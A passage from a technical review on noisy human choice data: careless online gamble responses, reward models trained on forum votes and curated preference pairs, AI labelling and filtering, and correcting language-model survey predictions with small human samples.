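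Seror's model gives another estimate of inattention in choices13k. It assumes that people switch between twelve simple rules, such as picking the gamble with the best possible outcome. Two of the rules are just "choose left" and "choose right", and together they received about half of the total weight. Seror considers this consistent with substantial inattention. However, these two rules always give an answer, while the others sometimes don't, so they may also get weight from choices that the other rules can't explain. Half is therefore likely to be an overestimate of inattention.

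The weight on the left and right rules also rose when the gambles involved more complicated trade-offs. This suggests that some workers answered easy questions properly and gave up on hard ones. Thomas and colleagues, however, assumed the same rate of guessing for every problem.

Laboratory participants can be careless too. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which such participants often failed to follow instructions, and another study in which Mechanical Turk workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check.

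### Did noise decide the contest between theories?

Guessing could have made the classic theories look worse than they are. In Peterson and colleagues' expected-utility model, the log-odds of choosing a gamble are proportional to its advantage in value. If 80% of people choose a gamble with a moderate advantage, 94% must choose one with twice that advantage. But if 27.6% of people guess, at most about 86% will choose any gamble, however large its advantage. The unrestricted network can learn this limit, and the Mixture of Theories has its fixed percentage for dominated gambles. Some of these models' apparent sensitivity to context might therefore account for people who weren't paying attention.

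In Seror's results, the rule-switching model had an error of 1.17, compared with 2.06 for prospect theory. Removing the left and right rules, which ignore the gambles, raised the model's error to 2.01, so nearly all of its advantage over prospect theory depended on those two rules.

There is also evidence that context matters for attentive people. Thomas and colleagues report that Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with 1,000 new problems and new participants recruited through Prolific. Prolific workers were nearly as careful as students in Gupta and colleagues' games. Seror also tested models fitted to choices13k, without retraining them, on the laboratory data from the 2018 competition. The unrestricted network predicted the students' choices far better than the classic theories did, so it had learned something that wasn't specific to Mechanical Turk.

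This is consistent with the poor transfer that Thomas and colleagues found, because a model can beat the other theories fitted to online data and still do much worse than one trained on students' laboratory choices. In their test on the 2018 laboratory problems, their version of Peterson's unrestricted network had an error of 2.24, compared with 0.64 for the network trained on laboratory choices. The test was also harsh because it included gambles with hidden odds, which Peterson and colleagues had excluded and their network could not represent.

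The Mixture of Theories was the most accurate model online, but in Seror's test its predictions deteriorated sharply on the laboratory data. When Seror shuffled the human answers at random, the model still fitted them about five times better than a constant prediction did, so it is flexible enough to learn meaningless patterns. The fixed percentage for dominated gambles, which it had learned from online workers, may also have made its laboratory predictions worse.

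BEAST had the opposite disadvantage because its parameters were set using the laboratory choices from 2015. It also assumes that people make fewer random errors when one gamble dominates the other, which fits the students but not the online workers. In Thomas and colleagues' tests, its error was 0.98 on laboratory problems and 2.53 on online ones. The networks that overtook BEAST on choices13k had probably learned, among other things, how often Mechanical Turk workers make random errors.

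### Combining BEAST with machine learning

BEAST-GB, the winner of the 2018 competition, can correct BEAST for the group it is predicting. According to Plonsky and colleagues, its inputs include the payoffs and odds, BEAST's predicted percentage, and 13 measures based on the ideas behind BEAST. The model uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it.

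Removing either BEAST's prediction or the 13 measures made the model less accurate in the competition. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the trees mostly adjusted the theory. Other theories were useful inputs too. A version of prospect theory with no randomness had an error of 14.06 by itself, again multiplied by 100, but a random forest that used its predictions had an error of 2.32. Using BEAST's predictions gave the lowest error, 0.92.

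In the 2025 journal version, Plonsky and colleagues report that on the two large datasets where BEAST-GB beat neural networks, it also beat dozens of behavioural theories. They conclude that a theory can be a useful anchor even where it predicts poorly on its own. The online results suggest this is because BEAST can indicate which gamble is more attractive, while the trees learn how far a particular group's choices are from unanimous.

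BEAST-GB also predicted behaviour in experimental settings that were not in its training data, and it was more accurate than simply assuming people would behave as they had in other settings. This is the strongest result in favour of including a theory, because users usually want predictions for settings where nobody has collected data yet.

Thomas and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, but less clearly than they first appear to. Training the online network first on BEAST's synthetic answers cut its error on laboratory problems from 1.94 to 1.38. But BEAST's parameters came from laboratory choices in the same 2015 competition, so the synthetic answers gave the network indirect information about how those students behaved. BEAST might not help as much with a group whose choices weren't used to develop it.

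The best theory also varies between datasets. *Beyond analytic bounds* describes a comparison of 58 models on another large collection, where a variant of prospect theory best predicted individuals' choices in two of the gamble categories. In the two competitions, which mostly concerned average choices, prospect theory did much worse than BEAST.

### Which group is closer to ordinary people?

One could argue that the online data are more realistic. People often make everyday purchases while distracted. The online workers also came from all over the United States, while the students attended two Israeli universities, one of them a technical institute. Students who are good at arithmetic and have come to a laboratory to make 750 decisions may compare expected values more carefully than most adults.

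The online workers also had less reason to think hard. Their bonus was a tenth of their winnings from one gamble, while the students received the full amount in shekels plus a fee for turning up, together averaging 45 shekels in the 2015 experiments. Clicking quickly may have been a sensible use of a worker's time, but choices made that way would be a poor guide to how the same worker would choose a pension or decide whether to settle a lawsuit.

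Carelessness is probably not the only difference between online and laboratory participants. Gupta and colleagues also had participants play two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one with a stronger temptation to betray the other player. The online groups cooperated a lot and barely responded to the change, even on Prolific, where few people answered carelessly. Prolific workers responded significantly only when the difference between the games was made much larger, and even then they responded less than participants in comparable laboratory studies. The people left in an online dataset after the guessers are removed may therefore still not behave like students.

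Neither group is a random sample of the public, and the experiments differed in country, age, pay and setting all at once. Which data to use depends partly on what someone wants to predict. A shop forecasting quick, cheap purchases may want the errors left in. An adviser who wants to know what people would choose if they concentrated would do better to start with the laboratory data, since few people would defend choosing a dominated gamble.

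Developers who test language models on choices13k have to make the same decision. *SimBench* (2025) includes it in a collection of tests of how well these models simulate people, and its default prompt gives the model the role of a Mechanical Turk worker in the United States, which is at least the right population. But on a gamble that students would choose 90% of the time, a model that predicts 72% will usually score better than one that predicts 90%. A developer who trains for a high score will therefore teach the model the workers' carelessness along with their preferences.

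A better comparison would give students and online workers the same gambles for the same pay and keep each person's answers. Researchers could then use some of the dominated gambles to identify online workers who were guessing, and check whether the remaining workers agreed with the students on the other problems. If they did, cleaning the online data would remove most of the skew. Otherwise, the two groups would have different preferences, and forecasters would need data from the people whose choices they wanted to predict.

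## Does cleaning or AI labelling improve large sets of preference votes?

As with the choices in the Mechanical Turk gambles, some votes on chatbot responses come from people who weren't paying attention, and others come from attentive people with unusual tastes. AI developers can rarely tell which from a single vote. Removing the careless votes should help a model predict what people prefer, but removing the unusual ones will make it predict more agreement than there is.

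### How a reward model learns from votes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take the $50 or toss the coin. Response A works through the odds, while response B says to take the money if the rent is due. A reward model reads each response and gives it a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a prediction:

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

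If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The penalty, or negative log-likelihood, is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty. If 73% of raters pick A, the average penalty is lowest when A scores 1 point higher than B, and if raters split evenly, it is lowest when the scores are equal.

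A reward model can therefore represent disagreement, but it gives each response the same score for everyone. If programmers pick response A 90% of the time and other people pick it 50% of the time, a model trained only on programmers' votes will predict 90% for everyone.

### What forum votes measure

Forum users scroll down a list of answers, whereas the formula assumes they compare two side by side. An early answer can also collect votes before the others are posted. *Promotion of Answer Value Measurement with Domain Effects in Community Question Answering* (2019) concludes that of two similar answers, the one posted earlier gets more upvotes.

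An answer's position on the page also affects its votes. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared votes on a real site with an experiment that listed answers in an arbitrary order. Position affected an answer's chance of being chosen in much the same way in both, so it seems to be a major cause of popularity. If so, a site that lists popular answers first will make them more popular still. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) also finds that older answers accumulate votes, but the main influence seems to be features of the answer that don't depend directly on time.

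These effects skew the votes, so collecting more votes doesn't remove them. Votes also reflect the tastes of one community, and they mean different things on different sites. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) points out that the quality of an answer is much more subjective on a forum about English than on one about mathematics.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested whether forum votes could teach a reward model about preferences in general. They took 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and trained the model only on which answer in each pair had more net upvotes, not on how many more it had. In one pair, the preferred answer, which gave advice on becoming a freelance web developer, had 11 upvotes and the other had 8.

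They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tested them on data from elsewhere:

| What the model had to do | Who decided the right answer | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a response with a planted error or one that missed the point | The makers of the test | Steady improvement at every size |
| Pick the correct answer in mathematics, coding or science | Answer keys and computer checks | None at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed at 7 billion, steady at 72 billion |
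| Pick the response a rater preferred | Visitors to Chatbot Arena, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No clear improvement at any size |

Only the last row is about predicting preferences, and one of the raters in that row was an AI model. The models learned from forum votes to recognise good answers, but beyond a certain point the votes didn't help them predict which answers other raters would like.

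Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. At first, the models relied heavily on length. They were right on 82% of pairs where forum users preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where users preferred the shorter one. With more training, the models relied less on length and got better at the second kind of pair. Many voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, like long, heavily formatted responses, so a model that stops favouring length can score lower there.

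Adjusting for length and formatting put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-rated tests. But it didn't make additional votes useful, and it barely changed the results for the trained annotators, which also showed no scaling trend, so style can't be the whole explanation. A simpler possibility is that the models quickly learned the preferences Stack Exchange users share with other raters, and that further votes mostly taught them preferences specific to Stack Exchange.

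Whether some apparent errors count as errors also depends on the model's purpose. One Chatbot Arena visitor asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. It doesn't, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The visitor preferred a false proof that it does, while the model gave the correct response a higher score. A developer would be pleased with that result, but it wrongly predicted the visitor's choice.

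The votes were still useful as a first stage of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on each of three curated datasets, with and without training it on the forum votes first. On Chatbot Arena choices, after adjusting for style, training on the votes first raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.7% with a curated set of about 7,000 pairs, but only from 68.1% to 68.9% with a set of about 800,000 pairs.

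### Filtering votes with a reward model

Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the votes by having an existing reward model score each pair and throwing out the pairs where it disagreed with the voters. The table shows how well a 7-billion-parameter model did after training on each set of votes. Random guessing would score 50% on Chatbot Arena choices.

| Training votes | Chatbot Arena choices | RewardBench |
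|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2% | 85.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 63.5% | 84.9% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 83.3% |

Filtering the Quora votes raised the score by 16 points on RewardBench, a public test of chat, reasoning and safety, but improved predictions of what people chose by only two points. Filtering the Stack Exchange votes made little difference, perhaps because that site already moderates its answers strictly.

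The choice of forum mattered more than the subject. Votes from a mathematics forum predicted chatbot users' preferences as well as votes from across the whole network did. This is surprising, and it suggests that some preferences are widely shared.

The researchers then trained models on the pairs they had thrown out. These models learned the opposite preferences and picked the losing response in about 62% of Chatbot Arena pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that apparent contradictions in forum votes are genuine human preferences, and that developers shouldn't assume they are noise.

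However, the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The filter discards a pair only when the vote contradicts the reward model, so the discarded votes would always be the reverse of that model's judgements, even if everyone had voted at random. The result does support the paper's other conclusion, that filtering this way teaches a new model to judge as the old one did. Quality filters on web text also pass on the standards of whoever picked the examples of good writing.

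Filtering can also hide disagreement. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer response A, and the filter's reward model scores A higher. The filter deletes the 30 votes for B, so a model trained on the remaining votes will predict nearly 100% for A. Most benchmarks won't detect this error, because they only measure how often the model scores the preferred response higher.

### Forty million pairs, with people checking some of them

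Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Skywork-Reward-V2* by involving people in the cleaning. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. AI models had labelled many of the pairs, so the data doesn't consist only of human votes.

The cleaning had two stages. In the first, human annotators checked a small set of pairs. The researchers trained a reward model and looked for the pairs it got wrong. They then found pairs similar to those in the unchecked data and had several AI models label them, with relevant human judgements in the prompt as examples. They repeated this eight times and finished with about a million pairs.

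The second stage was fully automated. A pair could stay if its label matched the prediction of the best reward model so far. Otherwise, AI judges reviewed it. A separate reward model, trained only on the human-checked pairs, also tested whether labels were consistent. The process kept 26 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues compared raw and curated data using an earlier collection of 16 million preference pairs. Adding 12 million raw pairs to the small starting dataset did not improve the model, but adding curated pairs kept improving the results. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

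They also compared cleaning methods within a single round. Filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised the score 2.3 points above the starting model's. Showing the AI judges similar examples with human labels improved on AI judging alone by 0.9 points.

It would be easy to conclude that human taste is the missing ingredient, but a further test suggests otherwise:

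| What the human annotators could use | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| (Starting model, before any new labels) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and full instructions | 74.2 |

Each group of annotators labelled a different set of pairs, and differences between the sets could change the score by up to 0.6 points. These differences could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from people choosing the response they thought better. Most of the improvement came when annotators looked up facts and had code tested. That is a good way to find the correct response, but few chatbot users do it before deciding which response they like.

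Even so, the curated data helped predict what users choose. One of the seven benchmarks consists of Chatbot Arena votes. The earlier 70-billion-parameter model predicted 64.2% of them, while the new 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 predicted 77.3%. A Qwen3 model of the same size, trained on the same data, predicted 70.6%, so the starting model matters too. WorldPM's lack of progress wasn't due to a noise ceiling, because these scores show there was still plenty of predictable behaviour to learn.

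Chatbot Arena's voters chose to visit a website for comparing chatbots. The other benchmarks mostly measure correctness, safety, or agreement with annotators or AI judges. None of these benchmarks tests a reward model on a random sample of the public, so a higher score needn't mean a model is better at predicting what most people want.

Liu and colleagues also reused discarded pairs by swapping the winner and the loser. This raised the average score across the seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, and accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes from 77.3% to 79.8%. Many of the original labels were probably wrong. But if a label recorded a minority preference, swapping it is worse than deleting it, because it turns a vote for the minority's choice into another vote for the majority's.

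### Random errors and real disagreement

Random errors seem to do less harm than one might expect. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models on the result. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. At the lower end, a model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to 55%, barely better than guessing, so Shen and colleagues are too generous in describing the datasets as extremely tolerant of noise.

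The flipped labels also moved the models' predictions towards 50%, as random errors do with survey answers. This matters much less to a developer who only needs a ranking than to a researcher who wants to know how many people prefer each response.

More data can compensate for noise in a ranking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels and found that performance improved with model size much as it did without noise, though the results fit the trend less closely. The paper's theory implies that noisy labels require more comparisons before this pattern appears.

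Larger datasets weren't always better. Shen and colleagues found that adding data usually improved accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset, but often didn't raise scores on RewardBench and sometimes lowered them. Training on 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset led to higher RewardBench scores than training on 140,000 pairs from a dataset about helpful and harmless responses. Choosing pairs whose responses differed clearly helped the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

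Statistical corrections for noise bring modest improvements. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flipped labels in three datasets and compared several methods. One standard correction reduced squared error by 5% to 18% compared with ordinary training.

Methods for correcting noisy preference labels often assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that the error rate differs from pair to pair, and proposes using a few clean labels to correct many noisy ones. Its example shows how hard it is to define a clean label. Raters who value emotional support may choose one response when the "true preference" favours another. If many people value emotional support, it isn't obvious why their choice should count as an error.

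Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to check the labels in five public datasets. In four of them, the model's judgements matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. The researchers then combined the five datasets and removed pairs that looked noisy or redundant, which left a collection 30% smaller than the best single dataset. Chatbots trained on it did better on the main benchmarks, which test things like mathematics, coding and general knowledge. This is good evidence that cleaning makes chatbots more capable, but little evidence about whether it makes people like their responses more.

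### Labels from AI judges

AI labels are cheap, and AI judges don't tire as human annotators do. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of Chatbot Arena votes. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between human annotators rating responses to general instructions. The two figures come from different pairs, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but it apparently agreed with human votes not much less often than a second human would.

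AI judges do best when a response is clearly right or wrong. On a test of difficult pairs, o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, picked the better response in every coding question but only 67.5% of knowledge questions. This result makes AI labels a reasonable substitute for human ones when checking code, but it doesn't show that AI judges match people's tastes in advice or jokes.

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained two versions of the same chatbot, one on human judgements and the other on labels from GPT-4-Turbo. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The version with AI labels scored 6.99 on a test that GPT-4 marks out of ten, against 6.72 for the version with human labels. Three human annotators, who didn't know which version was which, also preferred the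 one with AI labels, by 63 to 46 with 51 ties.

The AI labels' advantage is doubtful. A split of 63 to 46 could easily be chance, and the human labels did better with another training method. The version with human labels rose to 7.18 after the researchers tuned its DPO settings, but they didn't tune the other version. Reversing 75% of the AI labels lowered the score only from 6.99 to 6.98, so we can't use this test to judge which labels are better.

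AI judges also pass on their biases, and length is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 256 responses and submitted the winners to two tests with AI judges. Arena-Hard instructs its judge to value concise responses, and scores on it kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. AlpacaEval instructs its judge only to choose the best response from a human perspective, and its scores closely followed response length. The 72-billion-parameter model did best on AlpacaEval after only 600,000 pairs, before it had learned to choose shorter responses.

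Changing the instructions can therefore change which bias an AI judge passes on. But human voters on Chatbot Arena also favour longer answers, so replacing AI labels with human ones wouldn't necessarily remove that bias. Liu and colleagues combined several AI judges to reduce the influence of any one model. This works only for errors the judges don't share, and language models shared many errors when they estimated survey answers.

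### When models train on model output

AI labels affect which responses a model learns to favour. When AI also writes the responses, they may become less varied. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that training each generation of models on the output of earlier ones caused irreversible defects and eliminated the rarest kinds of output.

Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose 1% of people would give an unusual answer to a question, and a model reproduces this perfectly. If a developer trains the next model on 100 of its answers, there is a 37% chance that none will be the unusual one. The new model then has nothing to learn it from, and neither does any model trained on its output. Larger samples delay the loss, but rarer answers remain at risk. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding synthetic data to the original human data, instead of replacing it, limits the problem.

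Having people choose the best outputs doesn't preserve variety either. Suppose a model writes two kinds of response equally often, and people prefer the first kind 73% of the time. In each round, a developer shows them random pairs and trains the next model only on the winners. Over five rounds, the first kind's share rises from 50% to 62%, 72%, 82%, 89% and then 93%. The second kind falls to 7% of responses, although people would still choose it in 27% of direct comparisons.

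Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, describe earlier work in which repeated selection of this kind makes a single model produce what people like most. They studied what happens when two models also learn from each other's output, and proved that both models settle into a stable state if each round of training includes enough real data. The distance between these models and models trained only on real data is then at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

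In their main experiment, two models generated small images. The selection rule favoured warm colours for one and cool colours for the other. The researchers then increased the share of selected images in the warm-colour model's training data from 50% to 60%. When no more than 30% of its synthetic training images came from the cool-colour model, the increase made its images warmer, as intended. Above 30%, the increase made them less warm, because much of the added data came from the cool-colour model.

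This experiment made its selections with a formula for colour, so no people were involved. Zhang and colleagues also give a small mathematical example in which selection backfires even though the selected data point in the right direction. With the numbers they chose, however, repeated training would never converge, so the example doesn't describe a stable pair of models. The image experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that a company could pay for careful human selection and still end up with a worse model if it also trains on text from chatbots that other companies have tuned for different users.

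### When less data is better

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out mathematically when a developer should throw data away. In their model, each example is a point in space, and a flat boundary separates the two correct labels. The training labels come from a labeller whose boundary may be tilted. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries,

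share of wrong labels = arccos(ρ)/π

A labeller with a ρ of 1 makes no mistakes, and one with a ρ of 0.9 gets about 14% of its labels wrong. A filter, which can also be imperfect, can then keep either easy examples, far from the boundary, or hard ones close to it.

Training on a small set of hard examples gave the lowest error only when data were abundant and the labeller was very good. When data were scarce or the labeller was poor, keeping everything worked better than keeping only the hard examples. If a developer with plenty of data and an excellent filter must discard a fixed share of the data, it is better to keep the easy examples than the hard ones when the labeller is poor.

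Experiments with photographs followed the same pattern. Dohmatob and colleagues had one model label images, then trained a new model on a selection of them. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first model had learned from 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. Selecting hard examples with valid labels also stopped performance from deteriorating over several rounds of training on a model's own labels.

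The theory offers an explanation for conflicting results on training language models in mathematics. On the AIME 2024 competition, a model trained on 1,000 selected solutions scored 56.7%, while one trained on the full 59,000 scored 53.3%. On the hardest questions, more data raised scores from 28.4% after 1,000 examples to 64.9% after a million. The theory fits both results, but the first is weak evidence because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and the two scores differ by one question. The first result does show that the small set was about as good as the large one.

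The theory doesn't transfer easily to preferences, because it assumes that every example has one correct label. That assumption is reasonable for deciding which of two programs works. It also fits Liu and colleagues' success with annotators who checked facts. However, their models kept improving as they added more curated pairs, so less data wasn't better in their case.

With matters of taste, a hard example is usually a pair of responses that people like about equally. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each response in such a pair a near 50% chance of winning, so these votes provide the least information about which responses people like. A dataset of only hard pairs would therefore be a poor guide to what people like, but removing them would discard most of the evidence that people disagree. A developer who wants to predict how a population divides would do better to keep both hard and easy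 pairs, and to remove a vote only when independent evidence shows that the voter wasn't paying attention.

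## Can a small human sample correct a web-trained model?

A web-trained model can predict an answer for every adult in a country, but its predictions may be skewed. A random sample of a few hundred people has no skew if everyone responds, but it is noisy. Some statisticians argue that researchers can combine the two by using the sample to measure the model's error and then remove it.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the simplest version, which estimates an average, is algebraically the same as a formula that survey statisticians published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the connection. They extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with no assumptions about how the model works.

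### Predict, then correct

Suppose a ministry wants to know what share of adults would take the $50 instead of the coin toss. It has a file with the age, education and income of a million adults, and a language model estimates from each profile how likely that person is to take the money. The ministry also picks 500 people at random and offers them the choice. It then makes three calculations:

1. It averages the model's predictions for the million adults, which gives 58%.
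2. It compares the 500 people's choices with the model's predictions for them. The predictions average 59%, but 71% of the people took the money, so the model was 12 points too low.
3. It adds the 12 points to the 58%, which gives 70%.

As a formula,

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) in the sample

The ministry doesn't need to know why the model was skewed. The calculation also removes some of the sample's noise. The 500 people happened to be slightly more cautious than the public, so their answers alone would have given 71%. Their profiles partly reflected this, so the model's predictions were a point higher for them than for everyone, and the formula subtracts that point.

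If the model's predictions are too low on average, the first term is too low by that amount and the second is, on average, too high by the same amount. These errors cancel, so the expected result is the true share however skewed the model is. This only works if the model hasn't trained on the 500 people's answers. If it had memorised them, its predictions would match those answers and the ministry would find no gap to correct.

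### What the model has to get right

A useless model doesn't skew the corrected estimate, but it can make it noisier. Researchers therefore multiply the predictions by a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − λ × prediction) in the sample

With λ at 0, the estimate is the average of the human answers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and, with a well-chosen λ, is at least as precise as the human answers alone.

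Let r be the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. With many predictions and the best λ, the noise that remains is a fraction 1 − r² of the original variance, so

effective sample size = n/(1 − r²)

With 500 people and a correlation of 0.6, the estimate is as precise as one from 500/0.64, or 781, people. The margin of error on the 70% falls from about 4 points to 3.2. With a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is 500/0.96, or 521 people, which is hardly worth the extra work. The gain also depends on the number of predictions. At a correlation of 0.6, the ministry would get the precision of only 610 people from 500 extra predictions, but 743 from 5,000.

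The correlation measures how well the model predicts differences between people, not how accurately it predicts the overall share. A model that predicted 70% for everyone would serve the ministry's purposes perfectly but add nothing to this calculation. This is a problem for current methods, because even the digital twins had a correlation of only 0.20 with their humans.

Giving the model too much weight can be worse than leaving it out. If simulated answers vary as much as real ones and correlate with them at 0.2, using them at full weight makes a sample of 500 people only as precise as one of 313. Using the model's probabilities also works better than using one simulated answer per person. If well-calibrated probabilities correlate with people's choices at 0.6, single answers drawn from them correlate at only 0.36, which lowers the equivalent sample size from 781 people to 574.

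### Tests on real surveys

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) brought the method to social science in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. They treat a language model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative, with human answers as the standard. They also show how to calculate the best mix of expensive human answers and cheap predictions for a given study.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on three questions, about how much people ate, their standard of living compared with their parents', and the Supreme Court. For the correction, 100 human answers were used to adjust predictions from four language models, all now old. Without correction, the average error was between 35% and 86% of the true value, depending on the prompting or fine-tuning method. Correction with the best weight reduced it to between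 3% and 5%.

The corrected estimates came mostly from the 100 people's answers, because the best weights on the model's predictions averaged between 0.05 and 0.3. Across the questions and methods, the model increased the effective sample size by 1% to 14%, with a median of about 2%, so the sample alone would usually have been almost as accurate. Giving the predictions full weight made the estimates less precise in every case.

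A much larger test gave similar results. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, took 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions from two big American surveys. They predicted the answers from twelve facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. A census survey records the same facts for over three million people. Some predictions came from language models and others from conventional models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys.

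Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, used GPT-4o's digital twins for one set of 68 questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash for another set of 133. The best weight on the language model was zero for 26 questions in the first set and 40 in the second.

| Questions | Source of predictions | Typical gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
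| Diet and two opinions (Krsteski and colleagues) | Four language models | 2% |
| 37 opinions (Wei and Zhu) | Best language model | 2.8% |
| The same 37 opinions | Earlier rounds of the survey | 7.5% |
| 46 health questions (Wei and Zhu) | Best language model | 2.6% |
| The same 46 health questions | Earlier rounds of the survey | 12.2% |
| 68 behavioural questions (Ye and Yoganarasimhan) | GPT-4o | 3.7% |
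| 133 political questions (Ye and Yoganarasimhan) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5% |

A gain of 7.5% on the opinion survey is equivalent to 266 extra interviews. But the predictions behind that gain came from curated records, and web-trained models added much less. Newer language models may do better, though probably not by much if they have only the same twelve facts. The conventional health models had trained on more than six million earlier records, so 12% may be close to the largest gain possible from those facts.

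The gain was above average for some questions, reaching about 35% for people's ratings of their own health and their physical limitations, which depend heavily on age and income. Language models are also useful for new questions, which have no data from earlier rounds. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, and a conventional model needed nearly 1,000 human answers to match that.

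The method also works for experiments. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka) applies it to randomised trials in which the model predicts everyone's response but researchers observe only some of them. Correction matters here because language models often predict effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people.

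### Where to spend the human answers

Researchers can use human answers to fine-tune the model or to correct its output afterwards. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers about food between the two uses. The error was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction, and they recommend keeping most of the answers for correction.

If a survey has only one question, using even 20% of the human answers for fine-tuning may be too much. With 1,000 answers, that leaves 800 for correction, and the model's predictions must then correlate with human answers at 0.45 or higher to match the precision of asking 1,000 people without a model. If only 200 are left, the correlation must be at least 0.89. The biggest gain in the study, 14%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the model will also predict answers to other questions.

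Researchers can also use every answer for both purposes. Wei and Zhu split a survey into parts, trained a model on all but one, predicted the remaining part, and repeated this for each part, so no model predicted an answer it had been trained on. The gains averaged 6.5% for opinions and 9.8% for health, slightly below those from earlier rounds.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead changed how people were divided among the questions. Their rule sets the number of people for each question in proportion to the square root of the variance that remains after correction, so a question with four times the variance gets twice as many people. They used past surveys to predict this variance for new questions from the wording. Correction alone reduced the mean squared error by 3.6% and 1.5% on the two sets of questions, and adding the allocation rule increased the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%.

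It isn't clear how much of that improvement needed a language model. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out a similar rule in 1934, based on how much people's own answers vary. Since the models removed so little of the variance, a survey company could probably get much of the benefit by using its old surveys to predict which questions divide people most.

### Blending the model with the sample

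Bang and colleagues treat the model's predicted share as the answers of some extra respondents and average them in with the real ones. If a model is worth 23 respondents, 20 people plus the model should be worth 43. They set the weights using six survey programmes and tested them on a seventh, and the results closely matched this arithmetic.

Blending adds a fixed number of people, while correction adds a percentage, so the better choice depends on the size of the sample:

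| People asked | Blended with a model worth 23 people | Corrected, correlation 0.2 | Corrected, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 | 21 | 31 |
| 100 | 123 | 104 | 156 |
| 500 | 523 | 521 | 781 |
| 2,000 | 2,023 | 2,083 | 3,125 |

But blending removes only part of the skew. With a sample of 20 people, the model gets just over half the weight, so if it is 12 points too low on some question, the blend will be about 6 points too low on average.

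Human answers can also go straight into the prompt. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions without them were as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. This rose to 38 when Bang and colleagues showed it the real results for three other questions from the same poll, and to about 50 when they showed it half the poll. Using results from only 100 people preserved at least 79% of the gain.

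Some of this gain may come from predicting the answers of the poll's particular sample rather than those of the public. Recent results from other pollsters barely helped, while results from the same poll helped a lot. One reason is that polls ask sets of similar questions, such as opinions of several politicians. But questions in the same poll also have the same respondents, so their results share any skew in the sample. The test treated the poll's results as the truth, so a model that learned this skew would have scored better.

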